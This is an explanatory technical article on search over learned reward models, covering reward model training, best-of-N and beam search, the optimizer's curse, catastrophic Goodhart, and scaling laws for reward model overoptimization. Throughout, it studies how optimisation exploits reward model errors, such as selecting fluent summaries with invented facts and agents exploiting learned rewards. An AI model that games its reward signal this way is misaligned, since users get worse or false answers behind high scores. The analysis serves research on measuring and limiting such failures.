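# Planning by search over learned reward models, with learned policies and value functions

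## What does it mean to plan by searching over a learned reward model?

An AI system plans by search when it generates several candidate actions, plans or answers, scores each one, and chooses the one with the highest score. In chess or Go, the scores ultimately come from the rules of the game. Many other tasks have no such rules. For example, no formula determines which of two summaries is better or whether a robot has scrambled an egg well. For those tasks, engineers train a neural network, called a reward model, on human judgements and use its output as the score. A system that picks the candidate this model scores highest is searching over a learned reward model.

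When a user pastes a long forum post into a summarising assistant, the assistant might draft sixteen summaries. A second network then scores each draft, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

The policy writes the drafts. It is a function, here a language model, that gives the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) after the text so far. Because it gives probabilities rather than a single continuation, sixteen runs on the same post yield different drafts. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the policy as π(y | x), where the prompt x is the situation and the answer y is the action.

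A reward is a number for how good an outcome is. The true reward measures the quality the designers want, which here is how well the summary serves a reader who never opens the post. The system actually optimises a proxy reward, here the reward model's score, which can differ from the true reward.

A value function answers a different question. It predicts the total reward still to come from a given situation:

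$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

A half-written summary has received no reward yet. Its value is the average reward for the finished summaries that the policy would produce from that point. The same opening sentence therefore has a higher value when a better policy continues it.

The last part is a dynamics model, a simulator that predicts what follows an action. The assistant barely needs one, because adding a sentence to a text simply gives the text plus that sentence. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each reasoning step as leading to exactly one next state. A robot planner needs a dynamics model to predict where the egg goes when the arm tips the pan. Engineers either write that simulator from known physics or train it on recorded motion.

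### Training a reward model on comparisons

People often find it easier to pick the better of two things than to give either an absolute score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which behaviour was better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did the same with summaries of Reddit posts and released 64,832 comparisons.

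The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

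The network that produces the scores normally starts out as a language model. Engineers add a small output layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. For every comparison in the data, training then reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

If the answer that the person chose already scores two points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13 and the update barely changes the scores. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13 and the update pushes the two scores towards the human ordering.

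Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so a score of 4 means nothing without the scores of other answers. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The chosen answer in a comparison was only judged better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

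The labels are noisy too. In the summary project, hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some of this noise in their formula by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when the better option is obvious.

A chess player's rating rests on many games, but *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that language-model training often has more answers than comparisons, and that the theory for this case is underexplored. An answer the assistant has just drafted has not been compared with any other, so its score depends entirely on the similarities the network has learned to detect between it and the training answers. If the answer is unlike any of them, the training loss doesn't guarantee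 that the score is meaningful.

Experimenters have measured this weakness. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), one reward model was 72.3% accurate on familiar kinds of prompts and answers. Its accuracy fell to 65.69% when experimenters replaced certain words in the answers with random ones, and to 70.29% when they translated the prompts into other languages. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, reports a much larger drop. A model that had learned from examples of opening a drawer ordered 93% of pairs correctly on that task but only 51%, about chance, on closing the drawer. Its rankings still carried some signal on recordings of expert performance, where Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree, fell only from 0.94 to 0.72.

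This kind of mismatch is called distribution shift, in which the cases a model has to judge differ from those in its training data. A search can cause such a shift by itself, because the highest-scoring candidates tend to include the ones the reward model misjudges.

### Four ways to search

The running example uses best-of-N. The system draws N complete answers from the policy, scores each as a whole, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. Lambert notes that companies often use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on each query.

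Beam search works on unfinished answers. With a beam of four, the assistant might hold four openings of a summary, write four possible next sentences for each, score the resulting sixteen partial summaries, keep the best four, and repeat until they are complete. A standard reward model does not reliably score partial text because, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), engineers usually use only its output at the final token and discard its outputs at earlier tokens, both in training and afterwards.

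One substitute is a value function. Another, common in mathematics, is a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a piece of reasoning and learns from labels on individual steps. An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right. A PRM and a value function can score the same reasoning differently. Lambert describes the usual step labels as marking whether a step is correct, but a correct step need not lead toward a solution. A valid piece of algebra that leads nowhere should get a high score from the PRM and a low one from the value function.

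Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of possible continuations and visits the promising branches more often. On each visit, the program typically extends the tree at one point and estimates the value of the new position, either with a value function or by continuing to the end and scoring the result. It then updates the estimates for the choices that led there. Researchers first developed the method for playing games.

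Model predictive control (MPC) comes from engineering and suits machines that act in a changing world. The planner generates short sequences of actions, runs each through a dynamics model, and adds up the predicted rewards, often with a value estimate for the last state. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. Frequent replanning limits the damage from a poor dynamics model, since each new observation replaces a prediction, but it offers no comparable protection against a poor reward model.

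Whichever method the assistant uses, its users now receive a different mix of answers from the one that the policy would have given unaided. The standard measure of that change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here Q(x) is the original policy's probability of answer x, and P(x) is its probability after selection. The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the answers that the system now gives. If the policy writes two summaries equally often, and selection raises one of them to 90%, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If selection changed nothing, it would be zero. People often call it "KL distance", but it isn't a true distance, because swapping P and Q can change the value, which becomes 0.51 in this example.

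The measure matters because a reward model is often trained on answers from the original policy or a similar one. A small divergence suggests, roughly, that the reward model is still scoring answers like those it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues used this measure when they trained a new summarization policy on their reward model's scores. From each score they subtracted a multiple of the log of the ratio between the new policy's probability of producing that summary and the original policy's. They did this partly to keep the summaries close to those in the reward model's training data.

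### Exact outcomes, learned values and learned goals

Discussions of search often treat all learned scores alike. The errors that can arise depend on what the designers had to learn.

In Go, the rules determine who has won a finished game, so a program that could follow every line of play to its end would play perfectly without a learned score. There are far too many lines for any program to do this, so the remaining source of error is that the program may never examine the reply that refutes its chosen move.

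Go programs can reduce that problem with a value function, a network that estimates the chance of winning from an unfinished position. This introduces a second kind of error, because the network may give an 80% chance of winning to a position that is in fact lost. But the rules, which are not learned, still determine the right answer exactly and without human judgment. The program can play games to the end and learn from results that contain no error about who won.

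The summarising assistant has no such check. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes tasks of this kind, in which designers can learn about the reward only by asking humans. If the reward model scores a fluent summary with an invented detail above a faithful one, the error is in the goal itself. Following each line to its end does not expose the error, because the same network produces the score there. Correcting it requires outside information, such as new human comparisons. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while their agent learned, and report that this prevented it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

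These errors can also compound. Stiennon and colleagues trained a value function, as a separate network alongside their reward model, to predict the reward that a partly written summary would eventually receive. Even if that network predicted the reward perfectly, the reward itself could be mistaken. In a robot, a learned dynamics model adds another source of error, because the planner may correctly rate an outcome as best but choose actions that won't produce it.

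Success in Go is therefore good evidence that search can work with a learned value function, but much weaker evidence about search with a learned goal. Mathematics problems with known answers and code that can be checked with thorough tests are more like Go than like summarization. Wei and colleagues judge tree search most effective in tasks of this kind, where a final answer can be reliably verified.

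### Searching to act and searching to train

A system can use the result of a search to act or to train its policy. The assistant above acts on it by showing the user the highest-scoring summary and discarding the other fifteen, which leaves the policy unchanged. Lambert calls this best-of-N sampling. Engineers can also run the same search over many prompts and fine-tune the policy on the selected answers, which Lambert calls rejection sampling. Successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. When engineers repeat this cycle, using the improved policy to generate candidates for the next search, the procedure is a form of expert iteration.

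Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Stiennon and colleagues used, also changes the policy but needs no search. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

When the assistant searches to act, a bad summary that the reward model scores too highly reaches one user. Training on that summary makes the policy more likely to write similar ones, and the next round of search draws its candidates from the changed policy. However, engineers can inspect the selected answers before training on them, which is rarely possible when a live assistant has to answer a user within seconds.

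## Why does a wider search find the reward model's mistakes?

When an assistant picks the highest-scoring of sixteen summaries, that summary usually scored highest partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrated it. Each score is the summary's true quality plus some error, so picking the highest score favours both high quality and errors that raise the score. Drawing more summaries strengthens both effects. Whether the user gets a better summary depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes.

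### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in business decisions. A manager estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest case, in which three projects are all worth zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten projects, it averages 1.54. The bias comes from picking the highest estimate, since each estimate is unbiased on its own.

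The proof is short. Write v for a project's true value and ṽ for its estimate, and let b be the project that is truly best. The chosen project's estimate is at least as high as b's, and its true value is no higher than b's. Therefore

$$\tilde v_{\text{chosen}} - v_{\text{chosen}} \;\ge\; \tilde v_b - v_b$$

The right-hand side averages zero because b is the best project regardless of its estimate. The left-hand side, the manager's disappointment, must therefore average zero or more. This holds even if the errors are neither normal nor independent.

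Disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, since a clear winner needs less luck to come first. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper claimed. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54. Errors that all the options share also reduce disappointment, since they don't affect which option is chosen.

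A manager can be disappointed without having chosen badly. When all three projects are worth zero, she loses nothing by picking any of them. When their values are one standard deviation apart, she picks the best one 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick, but still overestimates the value of her pick by 0.54 on average.

In reinforcement learning the usual name for this effect is overestimation bias. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed it in Q-learning, a method that learns a value for each action in each situation. To update the value of one action, Q-learning takes the highest estimated value among the actions available next. If n actions are equally good and the errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε, that highest estimate is too high by

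$$\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

on average. With five actions and errors of up to 0.3, the excess is 0.2. It then enters the estimate for the preceding action, and later updates build on it. In one version of their simulated robot task, learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest reward was 1.

Best-of-N has no such feedback. The assistant discards the score once it has picked a summary, so an inflated score does no harm by itself. Only the true quality of the chosen summary matters to the user.

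### Equal-sized noise

Suppose that the true quality V of a policy's answers follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the error X in the reward model's score follows another one, independent of quality. The score S = V + X then has a variance of 2, half of which comes from quality. An answer's expected quality is therefore half its score:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

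Let m be the expected value of the largest of N standard normal draws. m is 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages √2 · m, and the winner's true quality averages half of that.

| N | Average winning score | Average true quality of the winner | True quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
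| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

As N grows, the winning score overstates quality by more at every step, from 1.09 to 2.29. Quality keeps rising too, but the noise removes about 29% of the gain a perfect scorer would have achieved, however large N becomes.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment, which treats each estimate as noisy evidence and combines it with a prior expectation. Here the adjustment amounts to halving every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the choice unchanged. So the optimizer's curse, on its own, doesn't explain why a wider search would ever give worse answers.

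### One bad answer in a thousand

Now suppose one answer in every 1,000 has a flaw that makes the reward model badly overrate it. Such an answer might be a polished summary that invents half its facts. The reward model gives it a score of 6, but its true quality is −3.

The chance that N draws include at least one flawed answer is 1 − 0.999^N. When one is present it nearly always wins, since an ordinary answer scores above 6 only about once in 90,000 draws. To a close approximation, then, the expected quality of the winner is

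$$0.999^N \cdot \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}} \;+\; \left(1 - 0.999^N\right)\cdot(-3)$$

| N | Chance of drawing a flawed answer | Average winning score | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.21 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.78 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.48 | −1.01 |

(For N = 1,000 the formula gives −1.05. The table's figure allows for the rare ordinary answers that beat a score of 6.)

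True quality peaks at about 1.37 near N = 60. By about N = 550 the system does no better than a random pick, even though the winning answer's score has kept rising. This is overoptimisation, and the reward model's mistakes on one answer in a thousand were enough to cause it.

An ordinary test of the reward model would hardly register the flaw, which lowers the share of random pairs the model orders correctly from 75% to 74.85%. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this. If a defect affects only the top share δ of scores, it can change the winner's expected quality by at most a fraction 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the whole quality range, so it stays nearly invisible until N approaches 1/δ. They also note that at N = 64 about half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores, which have almost no weight in an average over all answers. A team that tests its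 system at N = 16 therefore learns very little about how it will behave at N = 1,000.

### Heavy tails

True quality eventually recovers in this example because the flawed answers can't score more than 6. At N = 1,000,000, the best ordinary answer scores about 6.9, which beats the flawed ones, and true quality rises back above 3. If errors have no upper limit, the outcome depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer.

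A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

A standard normal error exceeds 8 about 50 billion times less often than it exceeds 4. If the error has a heavy tail, with the chance of exceeding x falling as 1/x³, it exceeds 8 only eight times less often than it exceeds 4.

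Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what follows for selection. Their score is again quality plus an independent error, and they select every answer whose score reaches a threshold t. (Raising t resembles raising N.) Three conditions apply. Average quality must be finite. The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail: when the sum of two such errors is huge, one of them almost always accounts for it. And extreme quality must be sufficiently rarer than extreme error. Then

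$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[\,V \mid V + X \ge t\,] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

Selecting for ever higher scores eventually produces answers no better than unselected ones. This is called "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus the reward model's error, and the answer scores 20. If quality and error are both standard normal, the most likely combination is a quality of 10 and an error of 10, which has a density proportional to e^−100. Ordinary quality with an error of 20 has a density proportional to e^−200, so a very high score is good evidence of high quality. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, an error of 20 is unusual but far more likely than a quality of 10, so nearly every answer that scores 20 is an ordinary answer with a large error.

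The same paper also shows that if the error is thin-tailed, with a tail that falls off faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound as the threshold rises. The example with equal-sized normal noise is one such case.

Gui and colleagues analyze best-of-N directly and assume that quality has an upper limit, as it does when an answer is either right or wrong. With independent normal errors, the winner's quality approaches the best possible as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tail is exactly exponential, it levels off above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average.

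Their simulations went up to N = 512. With four very heavy-tailed Student-t error distributions, the curve rose and then fell at all six tested levels of correlation between score and quality. With a fifth, much closer to normal, the curve was still rising at N = 512, although its theoretical limit is also the average. A curve that rises throughout a test can therefore still fall later.

When tails are heavy, a small KL divergence also does not prove that the reward model's errors are under control. Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can reach any average score with almost no divergence from the original. If the policy gives answers that score above t a total probability of c/t, its average score rises by about c, and the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

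Kwa and colleagues also tested whether a real reward model has heavy-tailed errors. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normal. They then used a gradient-guided search to look for strings that the reward model overrates. The best string scored only about 1.9 points above the average text, and the language model's probability of writing it was about e^−1340, so best-of-N would never sample it. They conclude that the errors are probably light-tailed. They also warn that their reassuring theorem requires quality and error to be independent, which they probably aren't in practice.

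### Larger errors on worse answers

That warning matters because normal errors can also cause a decline if they are larger for some answers than for others.

Suppose a policy produces two answers, and the true quality of its answers again has a standard deviation of 1. One answer scores 4, with an error whose standard deviation is 1, so its expected quality is 2. The other scores 5, but its error has a standard deviation of 3. Only a tenth of the variance in its score comes from quality, so its expected quality is 0.5. Best-of-N picks the answer that scored 5. The Bayesian adjustment would change the choice as well as the estimate, because it shrinks the noisier score more.

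Gui and colleagues prove that a wider search can select arbitrarily bad answers. Suppose the spread of the reward model's error depends on an answer's true quality and is widest at some quality level r. As N grows, the winner's quality converges to r, however low r is, because the spread of the error affects extreme scores far more than differences in true quality do. In their simulations with wider errors on worse answers, best-of-N did worse than random selection in the case with the largest fall. In one of the failing cases, the reward model still ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly.

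Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, find the same pattern for questions with right and wrong answers. They assume that a fixed share of the policy's answers is right. Scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and scores of wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If the two spreads are equal and right answers score higher on average, accuracy tends to 100% as n grows. If wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy tends to zero, even when right answers have the higher mean. In that case accuracy first rises, because the means dominate in small pools, and then falls. The turn comes at roughly

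$$n^* \approx \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the means are 2 apart and the spreads are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, the turn comes near n = 3,000. If the spread for wrong answers is 2 instead, it comes near n = 7.

Yano and colleagues also checked real scores from several reward models. They used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers often had the wider spread, and these are the conditions under which accuracy rises and then falls as the search widens.

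Distribution shift is one plausible source of uneven error. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) attribute a fall in best-of-N accuracy to the atypical answers that a larger N selects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at N = 512. When they subtracted a penalty for atypical answers from the score, accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 81.1%. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove that unfamiliarity caused every error.

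Such failures don't seem to happen in every setting. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 answers per question. The top-scoring eighth of answers did worse than the average answer in only six combinations, all on a Python programming benchmark. One of the six used a 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model, related to the one whose scores had looked well behaved to Kwa and colleagues.

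The shape of the scores was a poor predictor of where a cap on N would help. Gui and colleagues rated predictors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the spread of the top scores rated 0.355, worse than guessing. The true quality of the top-scoring answers rated 0.983. Ranking accuracy was close behind at 0.972, so flaws that it misses, like the one in the worked example, may be uncommon, at least for N up to 32.

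### A proposed limit on search width

Quality falls as the search widens when errors are rare but large, have heavy tails, or grow on bad or unfamiliar answers. Independent normal noise of equal variance isn't one of these conditions, yet *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) uses it to derive a maximum useful width for beam search.

The analysis covers language models that reason in steps. A beam of width k, with k continuations for each partial solution, gives n = k² candidates at every step. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. One candidate is right, and the other n − 1 are all worse by the same amount, Δ.

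The right candidate gets a single draw of noise, which averages zero. The best of the wrong candidates gets the highest of n − 1 draws, and that gives it an average bonus of about

$$B \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$$

Dalal and colleagues set this bonus equal to the quality gap Δ and solve for n:

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the gap equals the noise, the limit is 2.6 candidates, which allows a beam width of only 1, meaning no search. If the gap is twice the noise, the limit rises to 8.4 candidates and a width of 2. At three times the noise, it rises to 91 candidates and a width of 9. By this account, a modest improvement in the scorer helps far more than a wider beam.

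They also bound the chance of a mistake. While the remaining gap Δ − B is positive, the probability that some wrong candidate outscores the right one is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{(\Delta - B)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}$$

The experiment used MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered them at beam widths of 1 to 4, with three runs per setting. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. Each model scored its own reasoning this way, and lower perplexity counted as better. The other scorer was Math-Shepherd, a PRM that estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

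| Scorer | Model | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Perplexity | Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| PRM | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| PRM | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| PRM | Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

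The choice of scorer clearly mattered. At width 4, Llama and Mistral scored 11 and 13 points higher with the PRM than with perplexity, well beyond the reported standard errors. The evidence that searching with perplexity was worse than not searching is weaker. Llama's score fell by 5.4 points, about 1.5 combined standard errors, and Mistral's fell by 3.9, about 1.2, assuming the errors at the two widths are independent.

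Dalal and colleagues also looked at individual selections. In high-school biology, with Mistral and perplexity, 44.3% of 2,770 selections were decided by a score difference of less than 0.1. In one of them, a wrong path beat the right one by 0.009. They collected 25 questions that the model got right without search and wrong at width 4, and report that the wrong path consistently had the better score. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search for high scores will usually end with a higher score than a single sample has, whether or not its answer is right.

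### Does accuracy fall beyond the limit?

Under the paper's assumptions, every candidate's score has the same kind of noise, and the right candidate's score is higher by Δ before the noise is added. The right candidate is therefore always more likely to get the top score than any particular wrong one. Picking the top-scoring candidate is better than picking at random from the same pool, however large the pool.

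If the gap is twice the noise, the limit is 8.4 candidates. In a pool of 8, the right candidate comes first 71% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random pick. In a pool of 100, far beyond the limit, it still comes first 32% of the time, compared with 1% for a random pick.

The success rate drops from 71% to 32% because the model includes only one right candidate in a pool of any size, so the policy gets worse as the pool grows. If the policy were instead right one time in eight, a pool of 80 would contain about ten right candidates and seventy wrong ones. With the same gap and noise, a right candidate would then come first about 95% of the time, up from 71%, in a pool nearly ten times the supposed limit.

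This agrees with Yano and colleagues. Their turning point n* closely resembles the limit n̂, but with the difference between the two spreads in place of σ. When the spreads are equal, this difference is zero and there is no turning point.

Dalal and colleagues call the limit, n̂, conservative and write that search may continue to help beyond it. Elsewhere in the same paper they write that search beyond it "is expected to degrade performance", but the mathematics doesn't support that. At n̂ their upper bound on the probability of a mistake reaches 1, so it no longer guarantees anything, and accuracy may rise or fall with further search.

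The experiment can't support the stronger claim because it didn't measure Δ or σ. The paper infers the width limits from the accuracy curves instead. The limit is 1 for perplexity, since no width helped, and at least 4 for the PRM, since every width up to 4 did better than no search. The PRM runs stopped at 4, before any turning point appeared, because a single run on one subject took about a week on one A100 processor.

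If Llama and Mistral really did get worse under perplexity, a likely cause is a consistent bias, because equal-sized noise can't explain the decline. Perplexity is low for text to which the model assigns high probability, and a model can assign higher probability to a fluent wrong step than to a correct one. On questions where that happens, the gap Δ is negative, and each extra candidate makes a wrong choice more likely.

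The paper's practical advice, which doesn't depend on the formula, is to compare width 2 with width 1 on a small set of questions before trying anything wider. This comparison would expose a scorer with a consistent bias, but it would almost certainly miss a flaw that appears once in a thousand answers.

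## How far can a reward model be optimised before true quality falls?

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) made an early measurement using school mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They released the GSM8K problems together with a "verifier", a network that estimates the probability that a worked solution is correct. They fine-tuned a language model on about 7,500 training problems, drew 100 solutions to each, marked every solution by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier on those marks. They then used the verifier for best-of-N on new problems. With models of 6 billion parameters, the share of problems solved rose until N reached about 400 and then started to fall. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which turn up when the sample is large enough. For most of their tests they used N = 100, which gave most of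 the benefit with modest compute.

Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large solution-writer with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics. But knowing where quality starts to fall for one verifier isn't enough to predict where it would start to fall for a better one.

### A reward model in place of people

Tracing the whole curve requires measuring the true quality of the winning answer at many values of N and for many reward models, which is expensive to do with human raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward.

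The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of those comparisons and served as proxies. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy was then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and the gold model scored the resulting answers.

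One prompt was a riddle about something full of holes that still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy and N = 10, the winning answer was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. At N = 100 and N = 1,000, the winner was a muddled answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000, an answer about a pothole won, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are often this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

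### The KL divergence of best-of-N

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the original policy. For best-of-N a short formula gives it. Let u be the share of the policy's answers that score below a given answer. That answer wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. Selection therefore makes an answer at rank u more likely by a factor of N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

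$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The calculated divergence is 1.84 for N = 16, 5.91 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000, whatever the prompt, policy or reward model. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. If the policy often repeats answers, the real divergence is smaller, and if it always writes the same answer, the divergence is zero.

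### The fitted curves

True reward turned out to follow simple curves in the square root of the divergence, d = √D_KL. For best-of-N and for reinforcement learning (RL) respectively, the fits were

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in average gold score over the original policy. In the best-of-N curve, α is the initial slope and β determines how strongly the curve bends down. Each method has its own α and β, which also depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000 and report that the formula predicted the new results accurately.

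The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β), and its height there is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives the first expression as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25. These values are not fitted, although the slope is close to the one in the earlier example with equal-sized normal noise. The peak is then at d = 2, where the divergence is 4 and N ≈ 147. The last column of the table shows a worse reward model, with β doubled to 0.5.

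| N | KL divergence | d | Gain, β = 0.25 | Gain, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

Doubling β halves the height of the peak and moves it from N ≈ 147 to N ≈ 6. By N ≈ 147, where the better model peaks, the worse model's gain has fallen to zero. Overshooting the peak does much less harm with the better model. Drawing 1,000 answers loses only 5% of its maximum gain, because divergence grows slowly with N.

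In the experiment, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it.

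The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same divergence. This is weak evidence, from only two policy sizes, that the limit depends mainly on the reward model.

The gold model is the true reward by definition in all these results, so they show only how well one network can stand in for another. They leave out the error that arises when people prefer answers that only look good. A reward model trained on human labels would have both kinds of error.

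### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning diverged much further from the original policy than best-of-N for the same gain, and it also diverged further before overoptimising. Best-of-N can only choose among answers from the original policy, and its divergence grows roughly as log N. Each reinforcement-learning update starts from the policy the last one produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The same divergence therefore does not indicate the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

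Gao and colleagues also tested the usual safeguard, a penalty on divergence from the original policy like the one Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on true quality was the same as stopping training early. A team that knows where true quality peaks can use a penalty to avoid passing that point, but in these runs the penalty did not raise the peak. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their training algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy, even with the penalty set to zero.

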